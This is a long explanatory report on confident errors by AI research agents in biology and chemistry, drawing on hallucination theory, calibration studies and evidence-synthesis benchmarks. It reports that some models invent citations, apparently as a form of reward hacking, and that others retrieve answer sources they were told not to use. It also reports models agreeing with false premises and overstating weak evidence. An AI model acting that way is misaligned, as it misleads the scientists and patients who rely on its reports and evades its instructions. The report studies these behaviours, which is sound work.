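# Confident but Wrong Scientific Claims by AI in Biology and Chemistry, and the Safeguards Against Error and Misuse

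## What research agents produce, and why errors in biology and chemistry are costly

Biologists and chemists now hand parts of their research to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems search the published literature, write and run code to analyse data, propose explanations for the results and suggest the next experiment. Much of this work is useful, but some of the claims are false, go further than the evidence or leave out something that would change a reader's mind, and these claims can be worded as confidently as sound ones. Correct answers carry a separate risk, because knowledge that helps a researcher can also help someone who means harm. Error and misuse have different causes and need different safeguards.

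### From language model to research agent

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next and adding one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage of training as learning the distribution of language, or its statistical patterns, from a large collection of documents. A second stage refines the model, often to reduce false answers. The trained model produces text that resembles what people write about a subject, without a table of facts to look things up in. For a well-documented subject, such text is usually also true.

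A research agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that plans and carries out several research steps. A language model on its own answers once and stops. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026) attributes the difference to connections to tools and databases, which let the system break a task into smaller steps and adjust its plan as results come in. *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition that excludes systems that run one search and then write an answer, because they keep no lasting record, do not divide up the task themselves and do not change course in response to what they find.

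Suppose a biologist gives an agent a table of gene activity in chilled and unchilled plants and asks how cold affects them. A planning component splits the question into jobs, such as checking data quality, comparing the two groups, and finding papers on the genes that stand out. Several copies of the model do these jobs, some by writing and running code and others by searching the literature. Each copy adds a summary of its result to a shared record, which the planner uses to choose the next round of jobs. After the last round, the model turns the record into a report. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), whose worked example comes from machine learning, lists much the same steps and adds self-correction, in which the agent detects a failed experiment and tries again with different settings.

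These systems can be large. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that runs for up to 12 hours and links every statement in its reports to code or a paper. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a project with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research, in which thousands of agents looked for research leads in data from millions of brain cells. Some agents also control equipment. Hosseini and colleagues describe ORGANA, a laboratory system that takes spoken instructions, translates them into a standard language for chemical procedures and carries out the experiment. This includes cleaning electrodes, which would take up to six hours of a researcher's time. ORGANA flags ambiguous instructions and results that look odd for a person to review.

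The running record makes long projects possible, but it also lets early mistakes spread, because later jobs start from the summaries of earlier ones. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns that agents also sometimes alter verified data, and every later step inherits the change.

### What comes out

A research agent may give a factual answer, such as the boiling point of ethanol, which a reader can look up in a minute. It may also draw a conclusion from the literature, such as that most trials of a supplement found no effect. To check that, someone has to open the papers and search for any the agent missed. A data analysis takes even more effort to check. Rerunning the code shows whether the numbers come out the same, but a person with the right training still has to judge whether the statistical test suited the data.

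Agents also make claims about mechanism, or why something happens. An agent might report that chilled plants accumulate sugar because cold switches on a particular gene. Even if the gene is more active, the sugar is higher, and an older paper connects the two, the mechanism can still be wrong. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that observational data can establish correlations but cannot establish causes without further assumptions. Someone has to intervene, in this case by disabling the gene and chilling the plant again.

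The last form is the protocol, an ordered set of instructions for work in a wet lab, where people handle physical chemicals, cells or organisms. A reader can spot some faults in a protocol on paper, but others appear only when a person or robot carries it out.

### Hallucination, overconfidence and incomplete claims

A model hallucinates when it makes a fluent statement that is false or has no support in its sources or data. In a harmless example, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title with a year and a university, but none got the title or the year right.

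The definition has two halves because the meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, the word first referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage without support in the source document, even if the passage was true. It later came to mean factual falsehood in general. Liu and colleagues prefer a narrower rule, under which at least one claim must be false by a stated standard of truth, and a claim that nobody can evaluate counts as unknown. For research agents, the older sense of a claim without support in its source is worth keeping. A report may state a correct fact about a gene but attribute it to an analysis that never showed it, which would mislead a scientist who relies on that analysis.

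Overconfidence is stating claims with more certainty than their accuracy or evidence warrants. Imagine that six tomato plants on a balcony, with coffee grounds in their soil, grew taller than six without, and the write-up reads "coffee grounds make tomatoes grow taller". That may even be true. Twelve plants on one balcony cannot establish it. Liu and colleagues insist for this reason that anyone who grades a model's output should treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims. (Over many answers, researchers can measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy.)

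An incomplete claim is partly right but omits a caveat, a contrary finding or a limit that changes what a reader should conclude. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), who worked with NASA scientists, report an example from acoustics in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. Someone asked a model how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The model named a test and added that only 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. An expert called the answer "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main early test, which provided most of the lessons that improved the array. The model's developer also noticed that important information was missing, but only the expert saw that the answer got the sequence of tests wrong.

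Human checkers can look up a suspicious date or title, but they can notice an omission only if they already know what should be there.

### Why errors cost more than in software

Checking a claim takes longer in biology and chemistry than in mathematics and parts of computing, where a machine can test a candidate answer quickly and with little effort. Tomašev and colleagues cite Lean, a formal language that lets a computer verify proofs, as one reason AI has advanced so fast in those fields. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draw the same contrast and describe each biomedical test as "slow, costly, and partially informative". For example, an experiment that fails to confirm a gene's role leaves it unclear whether the claim is false, the cells were unhealthy or the measurement was too coarse, and it takes more experiments to find out.

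Some of the delays cannot be shortened. Tomašev and colleagues note that computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but laboratories still have to make and measure the materials. Testing a proposed drug molecule in stages may take a decade, and testing a claim about drought resistance in a crop takes one or more growing seasons. In their words, agents "cannot accelerate biological time". Simulations help to discard weak ideas early, but they only approximate the physical process, and an agent that optimises against a simulation may exploit its flaws.

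Software can also take a long time to check. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* observes that an agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but a person may need days or weeks to validate them. Software is still easier to check than a mouse study, because a programmer can write a test once and let the computer rerun it after every change. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) adds that an author structures the argument for a claim only once, but each new reader who wants to know whether the claim is reliable has to reconstruct that argument.

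A wrong instruction can also injure the person who follows it. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a chemical procedure in which every step seems correct but the mixture gives off toxic gas, and compares it to a program that looks free of errors but gives wrong results when run. Experienced chemists can often foresee such a danger, but an AI system may not. A wrong command to a robotic arm could also cause a spill. The paper presents both as possibilities, without documenting accidents. Errors can also harm people outside the laboratory. Hosseini and colleagues mention that an agent's errors could distort decisions about drug approvals, clinical practice and the management of natural resources.

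The remaining reason is the risk of misuse rather than error. Much knowledge in biology and chemistry is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of genetic engineering, where the knowledge behind a gene therapy might also help someone engineer a pathogen. They argue that such people have been held back by controls on materials, the years of training required, and the need for tacit knowledge, the hands-on laboratory skill that written instructions do not convey. They worry that agents, combined with automated laboratories that accept remote orders, may let untrusted people get around those barriers. Computer security also has a dual-use problem, but a software maker can often patch a flaw within days, while an outbreak has no comparably quick fix.

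### Right and wrong answers, well-meaning and malicious users

Tang and colleagues distinguish between risks caused by a user's malicious intent and unintended consequences of legitimate work, and argue that each needs its own means of detection and prevention. In either case the AI's answer can be correct or incorrect, which gives four situations.

| | Well-meaning user | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|
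| **Right answer** | The benefit of the technology: faster research, better medicines. A safeguard that blocks the answer forfeits it. | Uplift, the gain in what a person can do with AI compared with the same person using only other resources, here put to deliberate harm. |
| **Wrong answer** | Wasted laboratory work, false findings that others build on, bad medical or policy decisions, injury. | Often a failed or delayed attempt, though an accident could still hurt bystanders. |

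The table is simplified. Many answers are partly right, and a correct answer can still lead a careful person into an accident. A malicious user may also want false answers. Tang and colleagues mention the use of language models to fabricate medical literature, which corrupts the databases other researchers rely on.

The table still shows why one safeguard cannot replace another. A safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that flags requests or outputs in a restricted subject, is meant to stop malicious users from getting correct answers. It sorts by subject matter, so it does not flag a false claim about tomato genes, and when it flags a vaccine researcher's legitimate question, the researcher loses a useful answer. Repeating an experiment can expose a false finding before others build on it, but does not keep a correct, hazardous answer from an attacker.

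Some improvements that reduce errors also make misuse easier. A model that is more accurate across biology gives fewer wrong answers to well-meaning and malicious users alike. Errors are unreliable protection against misuse, because an attacker can ask again or compare the answer with published work. Developers also don't see a user's intentions. Tang and colleagues describe a "divide and conquer" approach in which a user makes a series of requests that each look innocent but together lead to something harmful.

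### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Theory can explain why a model would state falsehoods, and calibration studies measure whether its expressed confidence tracks its accuracy, but neither shows how an agent performs on a real project. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring, let researchers compare many systems on equal terms. They suit some subjects better than others. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says in Scientific American that biology is harder to measure than fields such as mathematics. Martin-Boyle and colleagues argue that automated scoring misses errors that a specialist would catch, such as a misrepresented cause or two theories treated as one.

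Expert audits address that gap. Specialists check each statement in a finished report, which shows how much of a realistic product holds up, though audits usually cover only a few reports. To learn where the errors come from, researchers experiment on the agents by changing the data or the instructions and observing how the conclusion responds.

Documented cases show that a false or incomplete claim has reached people, and sometimes how it harmed them. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody counts the claims that caused no trouble or the errors that nobody noticed. The best evidence of effects on people comes from randomised trials, which assign participants by chance to work with or without AI and then compare how they do. Depending on the task, these trials can measure uplift as well as the damage from misleading advice. Safeguards need separate tests. Tests of a classifier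 should measure how many dangerous requests it misses and how many harmless ones it flags. Validation checks a claim against evidence that was not used to produce it, so tests of validation should measure how many false claims it catches and how much time and laboratory work it takes.

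## Why language models state wrong answers with confidence

When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that the first stage of training produces such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. In their account, many of the errors survive later training because the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

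### Why true training text still leads to false statements

The argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random false ones, to sort into valid statements and errors. A language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement it might write. Statements above a cutoff (one divided by the number of possible false statements) count as valid, and the rest count as errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

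*error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ*

The term δ measures a basic form of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of real text that does. Training tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve the fit to the text. The ratio of true to false statements is also small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if a model missorts 10% of the pile, roughly 20% or more of what it writes will be false.

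The factor of two comes from the make-up of the pile. Suppose 15% of the real text consists of true statements to which the model gives a probability below the cutoff. A calibrated model must then put about 15% of its output below the cutoff. The true statements there are too few and too improbable to fill that share, so most of it goes to false ones. But real text makes up only half of the pile, so misjudging those true statements adds only 7.5% to the sorting error. False statements above the cutoff likewise count at least twice as much in writing as in sorting.

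Models recognize and produce correct spellings well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can know one only if the training text states it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already derived a lower bound on errors for such facts, and the 2025 paper extends it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to keep finding new ones. With 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training examples, the exact bound is lower by about one percentage point plus δ.

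Much of biology and chemistry consists of facts like this, such as the melting point of an obscure compound or the effect of a mutation that one laboratory measured once. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* lists invented gene names, wrong resistance mechanisms and non-existent references among the errors to expect. Rarity does not explain all of these errors. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though most papers are mentioned several times, on their authors' web pages and in other papers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that neural networks may be worse at storing titles than databases are.

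### How grading rewards guessing

Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that it will not remove the rest while developers judge models by accuracy alone. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they list graded answers this way. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

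The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can then expect

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. An error costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives the middle figure as 2, but the formula and the 2026 version give 3.) Take t = 0.9 and a model with an 80% chance of being right. It can expect to gain 0.8 points from right answers and lose 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points from wrong ones, so it should abstain. With a 95% chance it can expect to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

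In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with prompts that stated the penalty for a wrong answer. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading the remedy looked harmful, with accuracy falling from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the same remedy raised all four models' scores. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than they would have done by always answering "I don't know".

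Smaller models respond even less to the threshold t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt told them how likely their answer was to be right. A high abstention rate can therefore result simply from the prompt mentioning abstention. A scoring rule also gives a model an incentive without ensuring that the model knows its own chance of success, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out about an equivalent rule.

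### Is grading really to blame?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that the incentive account gets the cause wrong. In their view, a transformer, the network design behind most language models, continues patterns in text and has no internal way to detect when it lacks the facts. Better grading might make it write "I don't know" more often, but those words would be just another pattern. They propose an external checker, the Licensing Oracle, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it stopped every false answer in their tests. The checker is less useful to a research agent, because no store of facts exists for questions that are still open.

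Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Their proof applies only to models that closely fit the training text. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate. This example shows that hallucinations are avoidable in principle, but the program looks a lot like the external checker that their critics recommend.

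The 2026 experiment suggests that language models carry some usable signal of their own ignorance. Under a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt left the penalty out and 0.18 when the prompt stated it. Abstaining at random would have pulled the score towards zero, so the extra abstentions must have fallen disproportionately on wrong answers. The negative scores at higher penalties show that the signal, or the models' use of it, is still poor. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) fits these results, since it treats some hallucination as unavoidable and argues that grading makes it worse.

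It is harder to show that grading caused the guessing. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of Kalai and colleagues' work, described that work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". The later experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a more cautious model, but it did not change how any model was trained. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, comes closer by comparing versions of the same open models from before and after the second stage of training. On 900 questions about case law, science and medicine, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before that stage to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the later versions but lowered it in the three original early ones, as expected if training rewards answers that look well sourced. However, Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to invent a source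 is strongest, and it was not. Simple instruction-following could also explain the results. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its internal probabilities, by asking it for a number, or by repeating a question and counting how often the answers agree. They judge calibration by comparing these estimates with the share of answers that are right.

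The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence has a squared gap of about 0.90, compared with 0.36 for a wrong answer at 60% confidence. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size.

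A model can be well calibrated on average without helping readers find its mistakes. If a model answers ten questions at 95% confidence and gets three wrong, its accuracy is 70%, so its expected calibration error is 0.25 and its Brier score is 0.27. If it had stated 70% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but a reader still could not tell which three answers were wrong.

### What two medical studies found

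Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models at the Charité hospital in Berlin. They drew 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 for each of 20 medical specialties, from a collection at the level of undergraduate medical exams. Each model answered a question and then, in response to a second prompt, rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

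| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Calibration depended more on the subject than on the model. Average calibration error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. The measure counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Boie and colleagues' claim that an error of 0.10 means at least one in ten decisions is confidently wrong therefore holds only if the whole error comes from overconfidence.

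The results look worse when models have to explain something in their own words. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, wrote 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance in the prompt and once without, for a total of 12,000 answers. The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. Radiologists checked 1,200 of them, and their final verdict matched Gemini's grade 90.5% of the time.

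Grok 4 gave fully accurate answers 94.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93.8% and GPT-4o mini 83.9%. Stated confidence had almost nothing to do with it. The correlation between confidence and quality was at most 0.124, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Grok 4 gave itself 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers, and the other two mostly gave themselves a 9. Of the serious errors in the detailed results, 129 of 146 came with a confidence of 8 or more. (The abstract counts 131 serious errors.)

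That last figure is less damning than it sounds, because nearly all the answers had a confidence of 8 or more. Nearly all the errors would have too, even if confidence had been assigned at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores may contain some useful information, since it gave 8 or more to roughly 97% of its answers but to only 16 of its 26 serious errors. Still, someone reading a single answer could learn little from a scale on which almost everything scores 9.

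Some confident errors arise when a model follows a familiar pattern instead of the facts it is given. In an example from Shin and colleagues, a report on an 87-year-old recorded no relevant change, but a model whose prompt included the patient's age described a rib fracture that was not in the report. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions to provoke such mistakes. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a possible brain bleed, but has no brain. The best model answered 52% correctly, while five physicians averaged 66%. The study measured a model's confidence by how often its 15 answers to the same question agreed, and the Brier scores showed that the models were overconfident.

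GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to how leading models perform for scientists at the end of 2026. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the newest models in the scoring-rule experiment, came out in late 2025 and were still overconfident when errors were heavily penalized. Within the GPT-5 family, the largest model was the best calibrated, which suggests that calibration can improve with capability, though Gemini 2.5 shows that high accuracy does not guarantee good calibration.

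### Agreeing with a false premise

A model can give a wrong answer because the question contains a false premise. Part of the second stage of training rewards answers that people rate highly, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose a biologist asks why cold switches off a gene that it actually switches on. The model should point out the mistake, but if it tends to agree with users, it may instead fluently describe a mechanism for something that does not happen, and every sentence about the individual proteins may be true.

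In a related case, a third of the questions in Naboulsi's experiment had no correct citation, so any source a model offered was invented. The models almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it. They were open models, mostly smaller than the leading commercial ones. A missing source is not quite the same as a user's false belief, but in both cases the correct response is to reject the question's assumption, which right-or-wrong tests seldom reward.

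### Treating generated data as observation

Errors can also enter before anyone asks a question. Biologists increasingly use generative AI to produce data as well as text, for example to fill gaps in measurements or to simulate a comparison group. Burger (2026), in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, examines ten such uses in omics, the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. Burger worries that even an expert may be unable to tell a slightly hallucinated molecular profile from one that is odd but realistic.

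The harm a hallucination does depends on how the output is used. If a model proposes 50 candidate proteins and a laboratory tests them, a hallucinated candidate wastes time and money but fails the test. If generated values replace measurements, the hallucination becomes part of the evidence. For example, half the readings for one gene might be missing from the chilled plants in an experiment. A model that has learned from other plants, in which cold raises the gene's activity, fills the gaps with high values. A correct statistical analysis then finds that cold raises the gene's activity, but this finding comes from the values the model filled in rather than from the plants in the experiment.

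This can happen without anyone setting out to use synthetic data. Burger told ScienceAlert that the usual problem is real data corrupted somewhere in a long chain of processing (Öz, 2026, *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*). The same article mentions AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Its developers found that it could predict false structure in protein regions that have no fixed shape, though low confidence scores can warn the user. *From descriptive to generative* describes a similar risk in spatial transcriptomics, which maps gene activity across a slice of tissue. Models that fill in sparse maps can add signals with no biological basis, so the paper calls for independent validation before anyone treats such signals as discoveries.

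Burger argues that some uses are fairly safe by design, such as generating a null model, a simulation of what results would look like by chance. Hallucinations should make these chance results more varied, which makes real effects harder to detect without making false ones easier to claim. But if the generated data were too uniform, ordinary variation in the real data would look like a real effect, and false discoveries would increase. Burger assumes that the generated data has no obvious bias, but the article is an opinion piece without experiments, so it does not show how often that holds.

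### What single answers cannot show about long projects

The theory of Kalai and colleagues considers one response at a time and classifies it as right, wrong or an abstention. It counts a biography with one false date as an error, the same as a biography with ten false dates. Incomplete claims do not fit neatly into these categories. The incentive to guess still applies to models with search tools whenever a search fails, but the theory does not predict how often an agent's searches will fail or what the agent will do next.

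No one can convert a score on exam questions into an error rate for an agent's report. If a project had 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all 50 would be right only 36% of the time. Real projects are more complicated, because an agent may notice a mistake when its code crashes, one early mistake may spoil everything after it, and some mistakes make no difference to the conclusion.

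Exam questions also come with the relevant facts already chosen, whereas an agent must decide which samples to exclude, which statistical test to run and which of several hundred results to mention. It could make all these choices badly and still write a report in which each sentence is true. Such a report usually expresses certainty in words such as "suggests" or "demonstrates", so someone must assign a percentage to each word before computing the Brier score or expected calibration error.

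## Benchmark tests of scientific conclusions and laboratory safety

Some newer benchmarks are closer to real research than exam questions are. In these, an AI system summarises the evidence on a medical treatment, makes a recommendation from laboratory data, or repeats a published analysis from the raw files. The best published scores on these tasks range from about 0.4 to 0.6 out of 1. These scores are not error rates, because an answer can lose marks for omissions or for points the answer key does not cover, as well as for false statements.

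### Summarising medical evidence

In a systematic review, experts gather the studies on a question by a fixed method, judge their quality and state an overall conclusion. A review in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a standard reference in medicine, can take more than two years. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) turned this database into a benchmark called SciConBench. It had 9,214 questions by October 2026 and grows every month. For each review, a language model rewrote the objective as a question, and the reviewers' conclusion became the answer key. The system under test replies with one paragraph, usually after searching the web.

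A paragraph is rarely just right or wrong, so language models split both the reply and the key into atomic facts, each containing a single piece of information. "Two small trials found that ginger reduced seasickness" might become three facts: ginger reduced seasickness, there were two trials, and the trials were small. A grading model then labels each fact in the reply as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. The scores follow from these labels:

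*factual precision = share of the reply's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)*

*factual recall = share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the reply covers*

*factual F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Suppose a reply about ginger contains ten facts, and a review supports six, does not mention three, and contradicts one. The contradiction is that the reply calls the evidence strong, while the reviewers called it weak. Precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The reviewers' conclusion contains five facts, of which the reply covers two, so recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.46. Six supported facts can cover only two in the conclusion because the grader checks precision against a longer summary of the review. F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a system cannot score well by writing one safe sentence or by listing everything it finds.

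### Keeping the answer out of reach

An agent with a web browser could find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. Jung and colleagues therefore ran each system both on the open web and in a "clean room", where software removes the review itself, search results with "Cochrane" in the title, and anything published after the review. They also used only the 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the main models, to keep the answers out of the training data. The table gives factual F1 for some of the systems.

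| System | No web access | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| sonar-reasoning-pro | not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best score in both settings. Every system did worse in the clean room, by between 0.020 and 0.172. GPT-5.1 did better from memory alone than when it searched without access to the review, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from searching. Web access seems to have helped these models mainly when they found the review itself. The systems were instructed not to rely on Cochrane reviews, but agents retrieved them anyway.

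The open-web score is the fairer guide for someone with a medical question, who is well served by an agent that finds a good existing review. Researchers often want help with questions that nobody has reviewed yet, and the clean-room score is more relevant for those.

Jung and colleagues have since tested seven newer models in the clean room, on 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The set of reviews is different, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress.

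A near-perfect score is attainable, since the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as replies. But 0.95 is not an estimate of human performance, because an independent expert who read the same studies would choose different facts to mention and could score well below it.

### What the systems got wrong

In the clean room, o3-deep-research covered 31.5% of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions. The reviews supported 45.0% of the factual claims it made and contradicted 6.3%. They neither supported nor contradicted the other 48.7%, which does not make those claims false. Omissions and unsupported claims lowered the system's score far more than contradictions did.

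Contradictions look much more common when counted per reply than per fact. Depending on the system and the setting, between 44.8% and 84.0% of replies contained at least one, but longer replies are more likely to contain one. GPT-5.1 wrote about 53 facts per reply in the clean room, and 80.6% of its replies contained a contradiction, compared with 44.8% for DR Tulu, a small open agent that wrote about 16 facts per reply. DR Tulu's contradiction rate per fact was slightly higher, at 5.3% compared with 4.5% for GPT-5.1.

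Jung and colleagues read 30 replies to see what kinds of mistakes they contained. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, an eating plan meant to lower blood pressure, reduces the incidence of cardiovascular disease. The reviewers had rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low and considered the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive. A patient or doctor who read only the reply would have no reason to suspect that the evidence was weak.

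Other replies reversed the direction of an effect, although the published example is less clear. o3-deep-research wrote that large trials of early open surgery for bleeding in the brain had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. The reviewers concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Both statements could be true, because the agent was describing one type of surgery and the reviewers clot removal more broadly.

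The researchers also examined 20 step-by-step logs of the models' work. Six showed poor searching or a poor choice of sources, but 18 showed mistakes in combining the evidence, including two kinds that better search tools would not prevent. Models turned "very uncertain" findings into claims that a treatment works, in some cases after retrieving the correct review. They also reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

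### Google's AI answers and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues put the same 268 questions to three products that people already use for health information, with the open web available. Google AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, scored 0.384, and Google AI Mode scored 0.361. OpenEvidence, which is made for clinicians, scored highest, at 0.522, but still left out about half of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions. At least one contradiction appeared in 56.3% of AI Overview's replies, 59.0% of AI Mode's and 50.8% of OpenEvidence's.

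The Cochrane reviews were online when the researchers ran this test, so missing information does not explain the scores. The wording of the questions may have affected the scores somewhat, because the researchers asked for a full paragraph on the strengths, limits and contradictions of the evidence. Most people type shorter questions into Google, and a shorter answer would probably contain fewer contradictions but leave out even more.

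### Marking laboratory work with a rubric

SciConBench works because each question has an authoritative written conclusion, but much laboratory work has none. A scientist may have to choose an experiment or a drug target from incomplete data, and several choices may be reasonable. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes OpenAI's benchmark for such work, which grades each answer with a rubric that lists the points a good answer should contain and the marks for each. The 750 tasks come from 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience, and the average rubric has 25 criteria. Just over half of the tasks include files such as microscope images, data tables or genetic sequences.

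One task is to identify the most promising targeted treatments from a map of gene activity across a slice of cervical tumour. The points in its printed rubric add up to 76. An answer earns 6 points for suggesting the drug enfortumab vedotin, but only if it acknowledges that the drug is not yet an established treatment for cervical cancer. It earns another 3 for warning that drugs that work through the immune system may have little effect, because the tissue shows no distinct cluster of immune cells. An answer that omits both caveats but gets everything else right loses 9 points and scores 88%, well above the pass mark of 70%. The rubric therefore penalises missing caveats, but a passing answer may still lack one that matters to a patient.

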